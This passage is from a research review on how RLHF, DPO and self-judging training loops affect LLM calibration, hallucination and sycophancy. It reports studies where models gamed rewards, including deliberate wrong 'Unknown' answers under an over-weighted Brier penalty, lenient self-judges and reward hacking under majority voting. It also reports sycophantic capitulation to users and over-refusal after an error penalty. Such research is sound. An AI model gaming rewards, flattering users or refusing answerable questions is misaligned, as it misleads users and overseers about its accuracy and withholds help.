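The ordinary PPO run had no prompts requesting confidence ratings, so the reward model had none to score. In the next run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a rating, and the reward model scored the answer and rating together. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after this run than before it in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, the model's ratings were all close to complete certainty, and its AUROC fell close to chance, meaning the ratings barely distinguished correct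 answers from incorrect ones.

This result was expected from the audit, in which reward models gave a higher score to whichever copy of an answer carried the higher rating. Leng and colleagues suspect that the repeated prompt also did some harm by making the training data less varied. But the final two runs used similar requests and avoided the damage, so the reward was probably the main cause.

One of those runs retrained the reward model to prefer high ratings on chosen answers and low ratings on rejected ones. The other removed the rating before scoring the answer, then used

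adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the answer alone and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the running average, claiming full confidence adds a point and claiming none subtracts a point. For an answer one point below average, the effects are reversed.

Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them practical for open-ended requests, but both use the reward model's approval as a stand-in for correctness. The adjusted reward changes linearly with s, so its maximum is at zero or full confidence, as in the earlier toy model of approval. The good results with this reward therefore don't come from an incentive to report the true probability, and a model trained for longer might move towards those extremes.

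The methods did little harm to general helpfulness. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, ordinary PPO raised Llama's score from 7.34 to 8.00, while the two corrected versions reached 8.05 and 7.87. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, ordinary PPO scored 14.6 and the corrected versions scored 14.1 and 13.7.

DPO had no consistent effect on the calibration of stated confidence. In a public pair of Mistral models, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after DPO in six comparisons and lower in six. When Leng and colleagues continued ordinary DPO on a different set of preference pairs, without adding their confidence terms to the training objective, ECE fell in all twelve. The preference data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the use of DPO.

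### Factual errors

A model can state more falsehoods even if its confidence doesn't change. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) measured errors directly in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They applied DPO to seven open models that were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4o-mini scored the factual reliability of each answer from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations.

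| Model | Before | After DPO | After factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. The average rose only from 22.0% to 22.1% because a large improvement in Qwen3-8B offset the increases in other models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to preference data that reward fluent, confident answers regardless of accuracy. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of training helped Qwen3-8B so much.

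Some of the increases in hallucination rate may be noise. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which would fit a test of 500 prompts. If so, the rise for Gemma-2-9B amounts to ten more hallucinated answers, which could easily be chance. The average factuality scores of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B rose slightly while their hallucination rates went up. The 5.6-point increase for Qwen2-7B is harder to attribute to chance.

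The factuality-aware version of DPO uses GPT-4o-mini to label every training answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then requires a larger preference for the chosen answer when only that answer is factual, so those pairs have a stronger effect on training. Hallucinations fell below their starting rate in six models but not in Gemma-2-2B, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the base models.

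GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the test, so some of the gain could reflect its mistakes and biases. These probably don't explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA, a separate test whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Its accuracy in choosing the one correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. However, the method made Qwen3-8B slightly less helpful.

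The training data also included correct answers to which the researchers had a language model add hallucinations, and they rebalanced the mixture, so the results might not carry over to ordinary preference pairs. Leng and colleagues found little sign of harm on TruthfulQA. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.8% after DPO. After PPO, Llama's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 46.5% when it answered directly and fell by less than one point when it reasoned first. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because one uses an AI judge's factuality scores for open-ended answers and the other uses accuracy on a fixed test.

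### Paying for honest confidence

If a question has a known answer, developers can reward calibration directly, which a win rate can't do because it is not a proper scoring rule. The most common version is the one described earlier, a point for a correct answer minus the Brier charge for the stated confidence c:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward if wrong = −c².

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60% confidence, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 90%, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Exaggerating its confidence therefore lowers its average score by 0.09 points.

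If the Brier penalty has too much weight relative to correctness, the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. When the two are weighted equally, a model that has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence gets an average reward of p², so a better chance of being right always increases the reward. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes p × (2p − 1). On a hard question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt then averages −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero, which is better than an honest attempt whenever p is below 50%.

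*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that models learn to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on mathematics problems and questions about supplied documents. In one dataset, they removed two of the documents at random, which made some questions much harder.

| Reward | Document questions: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy |
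|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier charge | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus double charge | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The double penalty reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the harder document questions, where the reward most favors deliberate failure. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. Some models trained with exploitable rewards replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The double penalty made hardly any difference on BigMath, an easier set of math problems, so a test on easy questions might not reveal the problem.

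The paper proves which rewards are safe from this strategy. They must be proper scoring rules, and the average reward for honest confidence must never fall as p rises. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that training will go well, because the proof concerns the best possible strategy, which training may never find. Training with one safe reward, which includes a logarithmic penalty, reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

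Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with prompts that stated how confident it had to be before answering, and scored it with the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model learned to refuse too often, even when errors carried no penalty, and it hardly adjusted to the threshold in the prompt. Training it to state its confidence, and leaving the decision to answer until afterward, worked better. Although Wu and colleagues trained this small model on mathematics, its calibration error on SimpleQA's short factual questions was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more of them correctly.

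### Why models learn low confidence slowly

Even a well-designed reward can affect only the responses a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers. They therefore had few chances to learn that stating low confidence can be rewarded.

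Reinforcement learning adjusts a score for each confidence level the model might state, and a higher score makes that level more likely. In the simplest case, the push on the score for level i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that level and uᵢ is the reward it earns on average. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question, but states 90% confidence on 98% of its attempts and 30% on the rest. The Brier charge averages 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the lower number is much better. But its push is only 0.02 × 0.35, or about 0.007. If the model stated the two levels equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

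This may also explain why training for correctness alone tends to leave models overconfident. The reward does not depend on stated confidence, so it does not correct the high ratings a model starts with. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions*, models trained this way were generally the most overconfident of those trained with safe rewards.

Wang and colleagues address the problem with a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, correct responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%. They then train on equal numbers of examples for every target. The model learns its stated confidence from all the responses, but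 learns its reasoning only from the correct ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

| Training | Accuracy: mathematics | ECE | Accuracy: other | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Correctness minus Brier charge | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
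| SFT first, then the same reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Training for correctness alone slightly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics, the training subject, but increased it on other subjects. The Brier penalty reduced ECE substantially on both, without lowering accuracy compared with correctness-only training. The extra SFT round reduced ECE further on both, and accuracy was slightly higher.

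The Brier penalty alone did not fully teach the model to recognize hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not improve during this training run, though their benchmark averages for mathematics rose from 0.719 to 0.824. Models seem to learn from the reward to tell right answers from wrong ones, but less well than they could.

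### Hedging in ordinary prose

These experiments measured probabilities, stated ratings and errors, but their main results do not include how often models used hedges such as "probably" before and after training. A model could learn to give an accurate confidence of 40% in an answer when asked for a number, but still state that answer as fact otherwise.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues also had models rate their confidence as low, medium or high. After training with the Brier penalty, these labels separated right from wrong mathematics answers less well than two-decimal probabilities did (AUROC 0.736 versus 0.818). The extra SFT round raised the labels' AUROC to 0.796. Training can therefore improve verbal confidence, but putting a fixed label at the end of an answer is simpler than hedging the right sentence within it.

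Wu and colleagues' model comes closer to hedging, because it marks individual steps of a solution as uncertain. They had no labels for the steps, so they trained it to do this using only the correctness of the final answer. Preference training can also encourage expressions of doubt if the preferences favor them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes work by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), who used preferences to discourage models from presenting uncertain answers as fact. The trained models abstained more when uncertain.

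Ordinary judges may instead teach models to hedge less, since most of the AI judges in the EMBER benchmark accepted hedged answers less often. Stated confidence also rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers, which suggests that training on style can affect how models express doubt. If the mechanism that slows the learning of low ratings also applies to wording, a model that almost never writes "I am not sure" would be slow to learn when to write it.

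## Training loops in which the model judges itself

Models trained on their own judgments have won more comparisons for two to four rounds, but in some experiments the gains then reversed. We know little about whether these models also became more sycophantic, because the main papers on these loops tested helpfulness and general knowledge instead. The evidence on confidence is better. When the reward is the model's own certainty or its own majority answer, the model tends to become more confident, and long training can ruin its accuracy. Self-judgment also reduced false claims in an experiment where the scoring rule penalized them.

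### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, so that one model could do both jobs. The loop then ran as follows:

1. A separate model wrote new prompts, using earlier ones as examples.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
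4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced the second model.
6. The second model repeated the process, and DPO on its 6,942 pairs produced the third.

The team also used an outside judge, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training. Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints but did not choose the pairs. This may have ended training before flaws in the model's own judgment did much damage, so a loop with no outside judge might do worse.

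| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length | Natural Questions | MMLU | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SFT only) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1,552 | 33.1% | 69.3% | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2,552 | 31.9% | 69.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. Their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's, though people can favor longer answers too.

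Of these results, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions without answer options, comes closest to measuring factual errors. It fell by 3.6 percentage points over the two rounds of self-judging, while accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU hardly changed, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Training on long answers may have made it worse at giving short ones. Yuan and colleagues expected some decline on such tests because their training prompts were largely unrelated to the tests.

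The judge agreed with human rankings more often after each round, without any new human data. So a model can judge itself without drifting away from human preferences. But if people slightly favor agreeable answers, a judge that gets better at predicting their choices may also learn to favor those answers.

The loop helped less where answers are hard to judge. It did not improve the win rate on mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor performance in mathematics as a general weakness of earlier self-rewarding methods.

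### Training the judge as well

In this first version of the loop, the pairs train the model to write better answers, and its judging improves only as a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judging itself. The model scores each answer eleven times, compares different judgments of the same answer, and picks the more accurate ones. The good and bad judgments form DPO pairs. The method also limits length by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones.

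The researchers applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after SFT on grading examples. They also ran the original self-rewarding loop with the same length limit. The table gives Arena-Hard scores and win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with the win rates statistically adjusted for length.

| Round | Win rate: self-rewarding | Win rate: Meta-Rewarding | Characters: Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard: Meta-Rewarding |
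|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1,943 | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1,949 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2,001 | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2,064 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 2,003 | 29.1% |

Longer answers can't explain these gains, since the average length stayed near 2,000 characters. But the judge became more lenient, and its average score for a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five after two rounds of training. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the model chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second.

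The judge was not asked to be generous, so its drift toward high scores is direct evidence that a self-judging loop can turn a mild bias into a nearly absolute one. Scoring answers generously is different from flattering users, though. Adding half a point to every score leaves the preference pairs unchanged, because DPO uses only which answer scored higher. The harm in this case was that so many scores were near the maximum that the judge was less able to tell answers apart. A similar drift toward agreeable answers would be more serious, because it would change which answers win.

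Neither paper's main results include a test for that drift, or any measure of sycophancy, calibration or hedging. Such tests seem to be rare or absent for loops of this kind. The rising win rates cannot substitute for them, since GPT-4's judgments may reflect some of the preferences that would make a model sycophantic.

### Written principles

Developers can also give an AI judge explicit principles. The best-known example is Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022). As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a language model gives feedback on answers and revises them, and the resulting data trains a separate reward model. That reward model stays frozen, as in ordinary RLHF, so its judgments cannot shift as the assistant changes.

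Yuan and colleagues also report that RLAIF and RLHF performed about equally well in a comparison by Lee and colleagues (2023). Two assistants could perform equally well overall even if one made more false statements, because that one could be clearer or more thorough. The small effects in the value-rubric experiment described earlier bear more directly on sycophancy.

### Gains that reverse in the third round

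Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ran a self-judging loop on two models that had already been through DPO. They compared it with their own method, DICE, which doesn't ask the model for a score. DICE instead rewards an answer in proportion to

ln(probability after the latest round of DPO ÷ probability before it),

minus a penalty for length. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

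| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, scoring its own answers | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, scoring its own answers | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

All four runs were worse after the third round than at their peak, and the self-scoring Llama model ended below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Meta-Rewarding used a new sample of prompts in each round and was still improving in the fourth, which fits this explanation, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

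Self-judgment may not be the main cause of the reversal. Chen and colleagues also kept training Zephyr on a fixed set of GPT-4-rated pairs from UltraFeedback. Its win rate rose to 13.4% after one round and fell to 5.0% after the second. Llama kept improving slightly with the same training. Repeated training on the same data can therefore make a model worse even when an outside judge rated the responses.

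The DICE reward poses a particular risk of sycophancy because it rewards whatever the previous round made more likely, including side effects as well as benefits. Suppose the first round of DPO raised agreement with a false belief from 30% to 40%, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.56. In the idealized theory, each further round of the same strength multiplies the odds by 1.56 again, so agreement rises to 51% after the second round and 62% after the third.

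Without the length penalty, Zephyr's implicit reward also favored longer answers, and those it chose averaged 1,031 characters more than those it rejected. Chen and colleagues mixed some of the original preference pairs back into training, because a model trained only on its own data may keep reinforcing its existing judgments. For Zephyr, an equal mixture worked best.

### A judge that shares the writer's history

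Evidence is mixed on whether models favor their own writing. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Zheng and colleagues that found only limited evidence of this, and work by Li and colleagues (2023) that found models favored machine-written answers over human ones more than people did. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for its own writing can't affect which one it chooses, but a blind spot in both its writing and its judging can.

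Pan and colleagues studied self-judging without changing any weights. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 scoring each draft and suggesting improvements. Three people also graded each draft by the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one draft of the same essay. The GPT-3.5 judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off or fell.

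GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ones when it was given each draft separately, so a lack of grading skill doesn't explain the inflation. The gap between its scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4 in both roles, the problem was milder, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

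The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop is given only a prompt and an answer, like the judge that did not drift. Hiding the history from the judge removes one source of shared error, but the writer and the judge can still develop the same errors because they share weights, which training changes in every round.

### Rewarding certainty and majority answers

Some training loops for reasoning models don't use written judgments. In majority voting, the model solves a problem several times and earns a reward for each solution that reaches the most common answer. Other loops reward the model for being certain of each next token. These signals can be useful. Fu and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which a model's own log-probabilities were a better reward for reasoning tasks than trained reward models.

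An example shows why such a loop can help at first. Suppose a model is right in seven tries out of ten on 60% of problems and in only three tries out of ten on the rest, and that whenever it gets a given problem wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 54%. Majority voting rewards the right answers in the first group and the wrong ones in the second, until the model gives the same answer to a problem every time. Its accuracy is then 60%, a gain of 6 percentage points, but the share of tries in which it gives its most common answer has risen from 70% to 100%.

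A model that trains on its own judgments can end up less accurate than when it started. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance under majority voting improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers, which served as the training targets, had been growing less accurate before the sharp decline.

The example above cannot produce such a decline because it treats every problem separately. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the decline to the weights that problems share. A change that shifts all answers the same way, such as toward a particular format or number, is rewarded on every problem rather than just one. More training problems should therefore make collapse more likely. The paper cites earlier results in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. It also reports that removing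 the shared direction prevented collapse entirely.

Agreeing with the user more often and sounding more confident could also be changes of this kind, since both can affect answers to many prompts at once. This is a conjecture, because this evidence comes from training on problems with definite answers rather than on conversations.

How soon a loop fails depends on the model and the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science questions under both majority voting and self-certainty, a reward for next-token probabilities that are far from uniform. On mathematics, a math-specialized version stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), self-certainty was stable but brought little improvement. Training with majority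 voting or rewards for low entropy (a measure of uncertainty) collapsed sooner when the model made 16 or more attempts per problem.

### What happens to calibration over the rounds

A loop can damage calibration with little loss of accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested a loop with no judge. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions and was trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 MMLU questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, and its AUROC also barely changed.

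The starting model was already 96% confident on average, so its ECE had little room to rise. The researchers therefore rescaled its probabilities to match its accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to the final model. After five rounds, the model's average rescaled confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Accuracy on the fifth of answers with the highest confidence fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

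Training a model on its own answers does not have to make it more certain. Random samples from a model occur, on average, as often as the model's probabilities predict, so a single pass over them does not, on average, push the model in any direction. The loop did not meet these conditions because it trained on each answer twice, which caused most of the rise in certainty, and excluded improbable tokens during sampling. When the researchers removed both features, the model's certainty about its generated answers stayed flat, though they ran this version only once.

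Selecting answers by confidence worsened calibration. When the model trained on the more confident half of its answers, its final confidence was 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low when it trained on a random half. The confident-half experiment was also run only once, though its result fits the covariance theorem described earlier. A judge that scores answers by a rubric would have the same effect only if its scores rise with the model's certainty.

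Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that two small models grew more overconfident over rounds of self-feedback, and that their high-confidence answers became less accurate. In most of the tests, the model revised its answers in response to its own comments without training on them, so the results are weaker evidence about self-rewarding. The paper's abstract favors recalibrating after every round to correct the overconfidence, but its results favor recalibrating once at the end.

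Overconfidence also occurs without self-judgment. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds severe overconfidence in models trained with rewards for verified answers. Overconfidence in a reasoning model trained on its own judgments is therefore weak evidence that self-judging caused the problem, unless a copy trained on verified answers is better calibrated.

### Rewarding true claims and restraint

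Self-evaluation can also be used to reduce falsehoods. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) had models write biographies and accounts of historical events. Their method, ReSearch, samples several drafts and splits them into separate claims. The model rates how well each claim agrees with the other drafts, on the theory that facts it knows will recur while invented claims will vary. Claims that seem likely to be true are added to the prompt to improve the next set of drafts.

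Each draft then receives the score

true claims − [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × false claims,

using the model's estimates of which claims are true. Here ρ is a target accuracy, and refusing to answer scores zero. The penalty is the one that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers on benchmarks. With a target of 80%, a false claim costs four points, so a draft with nine true claims and one false one scores 5. A draft with seven true and three false claims scores −5, which is worse than a refusal. The model finally trains on these scored drafts and refusals.

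After this training, Llama 2 7B made more claims than the Llama 2 70B chat model and was at least as accurate. Mistral 7B became more accurate than every baseline. A larger model with access to Wikipedia checked the claims, so these gains can't just reflect inflated self-scores.

The scoring rule matters because average accuracy alone would give a draft with one claim, if true, the same score as a draft with a thousand true claims. Piché and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2023) in which DPO with such an average reduced falsehoods in short biographies. But the average doesn't reward a model for adding detail where it can do so accurately, and it doesn't define a score for refusals.

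### Why some loops help and others harm

ReSearch and majority voting both treat agreement among a model's own samples as a sign of truth. ReSearch scores a set of drafts before training on them, so the model can't raise those scores by making its later answers more alike. Majority voting recomputes its target as the model changes, so the model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. ReSearch also offers a safe alternative to guessing.

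Information from outside the loop can prevent a collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* reports that performance stabilized when wrong majority answers were removed from training. Doing this for every problem requires an answer key, but the experiment shows that the wrong targets caused the damage, not self-training itself.

Outside information can also overcorrect confidence. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers, its confidence ended 19 points too low. They largely corrected this, without new labels, by rescaling the probabilities so that their average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated starting model. This reduced ECE from 0.192 to 0.074.

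Agreement among a model's samples is a poor safeguard against sycophancy. If a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model accepts this in nine drafts out of ten, a loop that scores claims by agreement will rate the false claim as reliable. The loop could instead compare the claim with the model's answers to a neutral prompt, as some sycophancy tests do, though this would miss errors that the model also makes under the neutral prompt.

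## Comparing models before and after each training stage

A few developers publish their models' checkpoints, so researchers can test the same model before and after preference training. On most of these tests, the SFT checkpoint is already about as sycophantic as the finished model, and preference training raises some kinds of sycophancy and lowers others. The clearest rise is in OLMo 3, which gave in to plain objections more than twice as often after DPO. Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often. Models also become more confident in their answers after pretraining, and their token probabilities become less well calibrated.

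### The dispute over base models

If a base model, which has had only pretraining, already defers to users, preference training can't be the original source of the habit. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with prompts that introduced a user with particular political, philosophical or research opinions and then asked for the model's view. According to the account in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large base models already sided with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

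Later results conflicted on whether base models are sycophantic. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran the research-opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and responses) increased it.

The strongest recent evidence against Perez and colleagues' result is in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested models on prompts with misleading cues, such as a casual hint, a wrongly labeled example or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. Base models generally followed the cues much less than alignment-tuned models did, and the cues left a much weaker trace in the base models' internal activations. But comparing base and finished models can't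 separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) through their released checkpoints. They used three tests:

- **Dropped answers.** SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one.
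- **Opinions.** The prompts from Perez and colleagues show how often the model sides with the user's stated view. A model with no leaning would score 50%.
- **Advice.** Four measures from ELEPHANT cover validation, indirect guidance and acceptance of the user's framing.

In the preference stage, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 was trained with a related method, APO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a final round of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checks instead of preferences. SmolLM3's final version merges two checkpoints.

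| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
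| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT score is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of the preference stage. It is Tülu 3's opinion score after SFT (84.8%) as a share of its score after the preference stage (92.0%). Measured from the neutral point of 50%, the score rose from 34.8 to 42.0 points, so SFT still accounts for most of the lean toward the user (83%).

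Sycophancy can also rise at a stage that involves neither imitation nor preferences. The largest jump in OLMo 3's opinion score, 11.7 points, came during RLVR. SmolLM3's opinion score had already reached 96.1% before SFT, after an extra stage of training on reasoning data. That stage cut its rate of dropped answers to 24.5%, but SFT raised it again to 53.4%.

### Changes that cancel out in the advice score

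The advice score moved by no more than 4 points during preference training, but some of its ingredients moved much further. One set of prompts consists of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO changed OLMo 3's behavior as follows:

| OLMo 3's replies | SFT | DPO | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the writer | 74.0% | 87.6% | 6.7% |
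| Give indirect guidance | 65.8% | 83.9% | 4.2% |
| Accept the writer's framing | 87.7% | 70.5% | 64.6% |

After DPO, the model questioned the writer's account more often, but it was also more soothing and less direct. The advice score counts only the first of these three measures. Tülu 3's advice score fell by 0.8 points, even though its rate of indirect guidance on the same posts rose from 67.2% to 82.8%. If the score averaged all seven measures that Yang and colleagues report for open-ended replies, that fall would become a rise of 1.5 points, and preference training would have raised sycophancy in five of nine cases.

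In a simpler test, each model only had to judge whether the writer was at fault. Preference training made SmolLM3 much less likely to excuse a writer whom the forum had blamed, with the rate falling from 81.7% to 54.2%. The rate rose from 88.4% to 90.6% for OLMo 3 and from 95.2% to 99.1% for Tülu 3. SmolLM3 also failed to give a readable verdict more often after this stage, but the increase of 6.5 percentage points is too small to explain most of the fall.

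### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues then asked which training data could have taught these habits. They took 450 of the opinion prompts, each with two possible answers, and recorded the final model's internal activations once with the agreeing answer and once with the other. The average difference gives a direction, v, that should represent agreement with the user. They scored each training example x as

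score(x) = (average activation on x − average activation over the training data) · v.

A positive score means that an example lies further toward agreement than the average training example. To check the direction, the researchers added it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 new prompts. Sycophancy, which a judge scored from 0 to 100, rose by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. It rose by only 0.8 in OLMo 3, so the scores along this direction deserve less trust for that model.

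| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | Chosen minus rejected answers | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | +0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | +0.021 | 7 |

The two kinds of data have similar average scores, but the models were trained on far more SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that most of a model's exposure to sycophancy probably happens during SFT.

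However, the teacher experiments showed that models trained with DPO learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to what they learn, and the fourth column matters more than the third. The fourth column is positive for all three models, so the preference data did favor the agreeing direction. That fits the rise in Tülu 3's opinion score but not the fall in its rate of dropped answers, perhaps because the direction came from opinion prompts.

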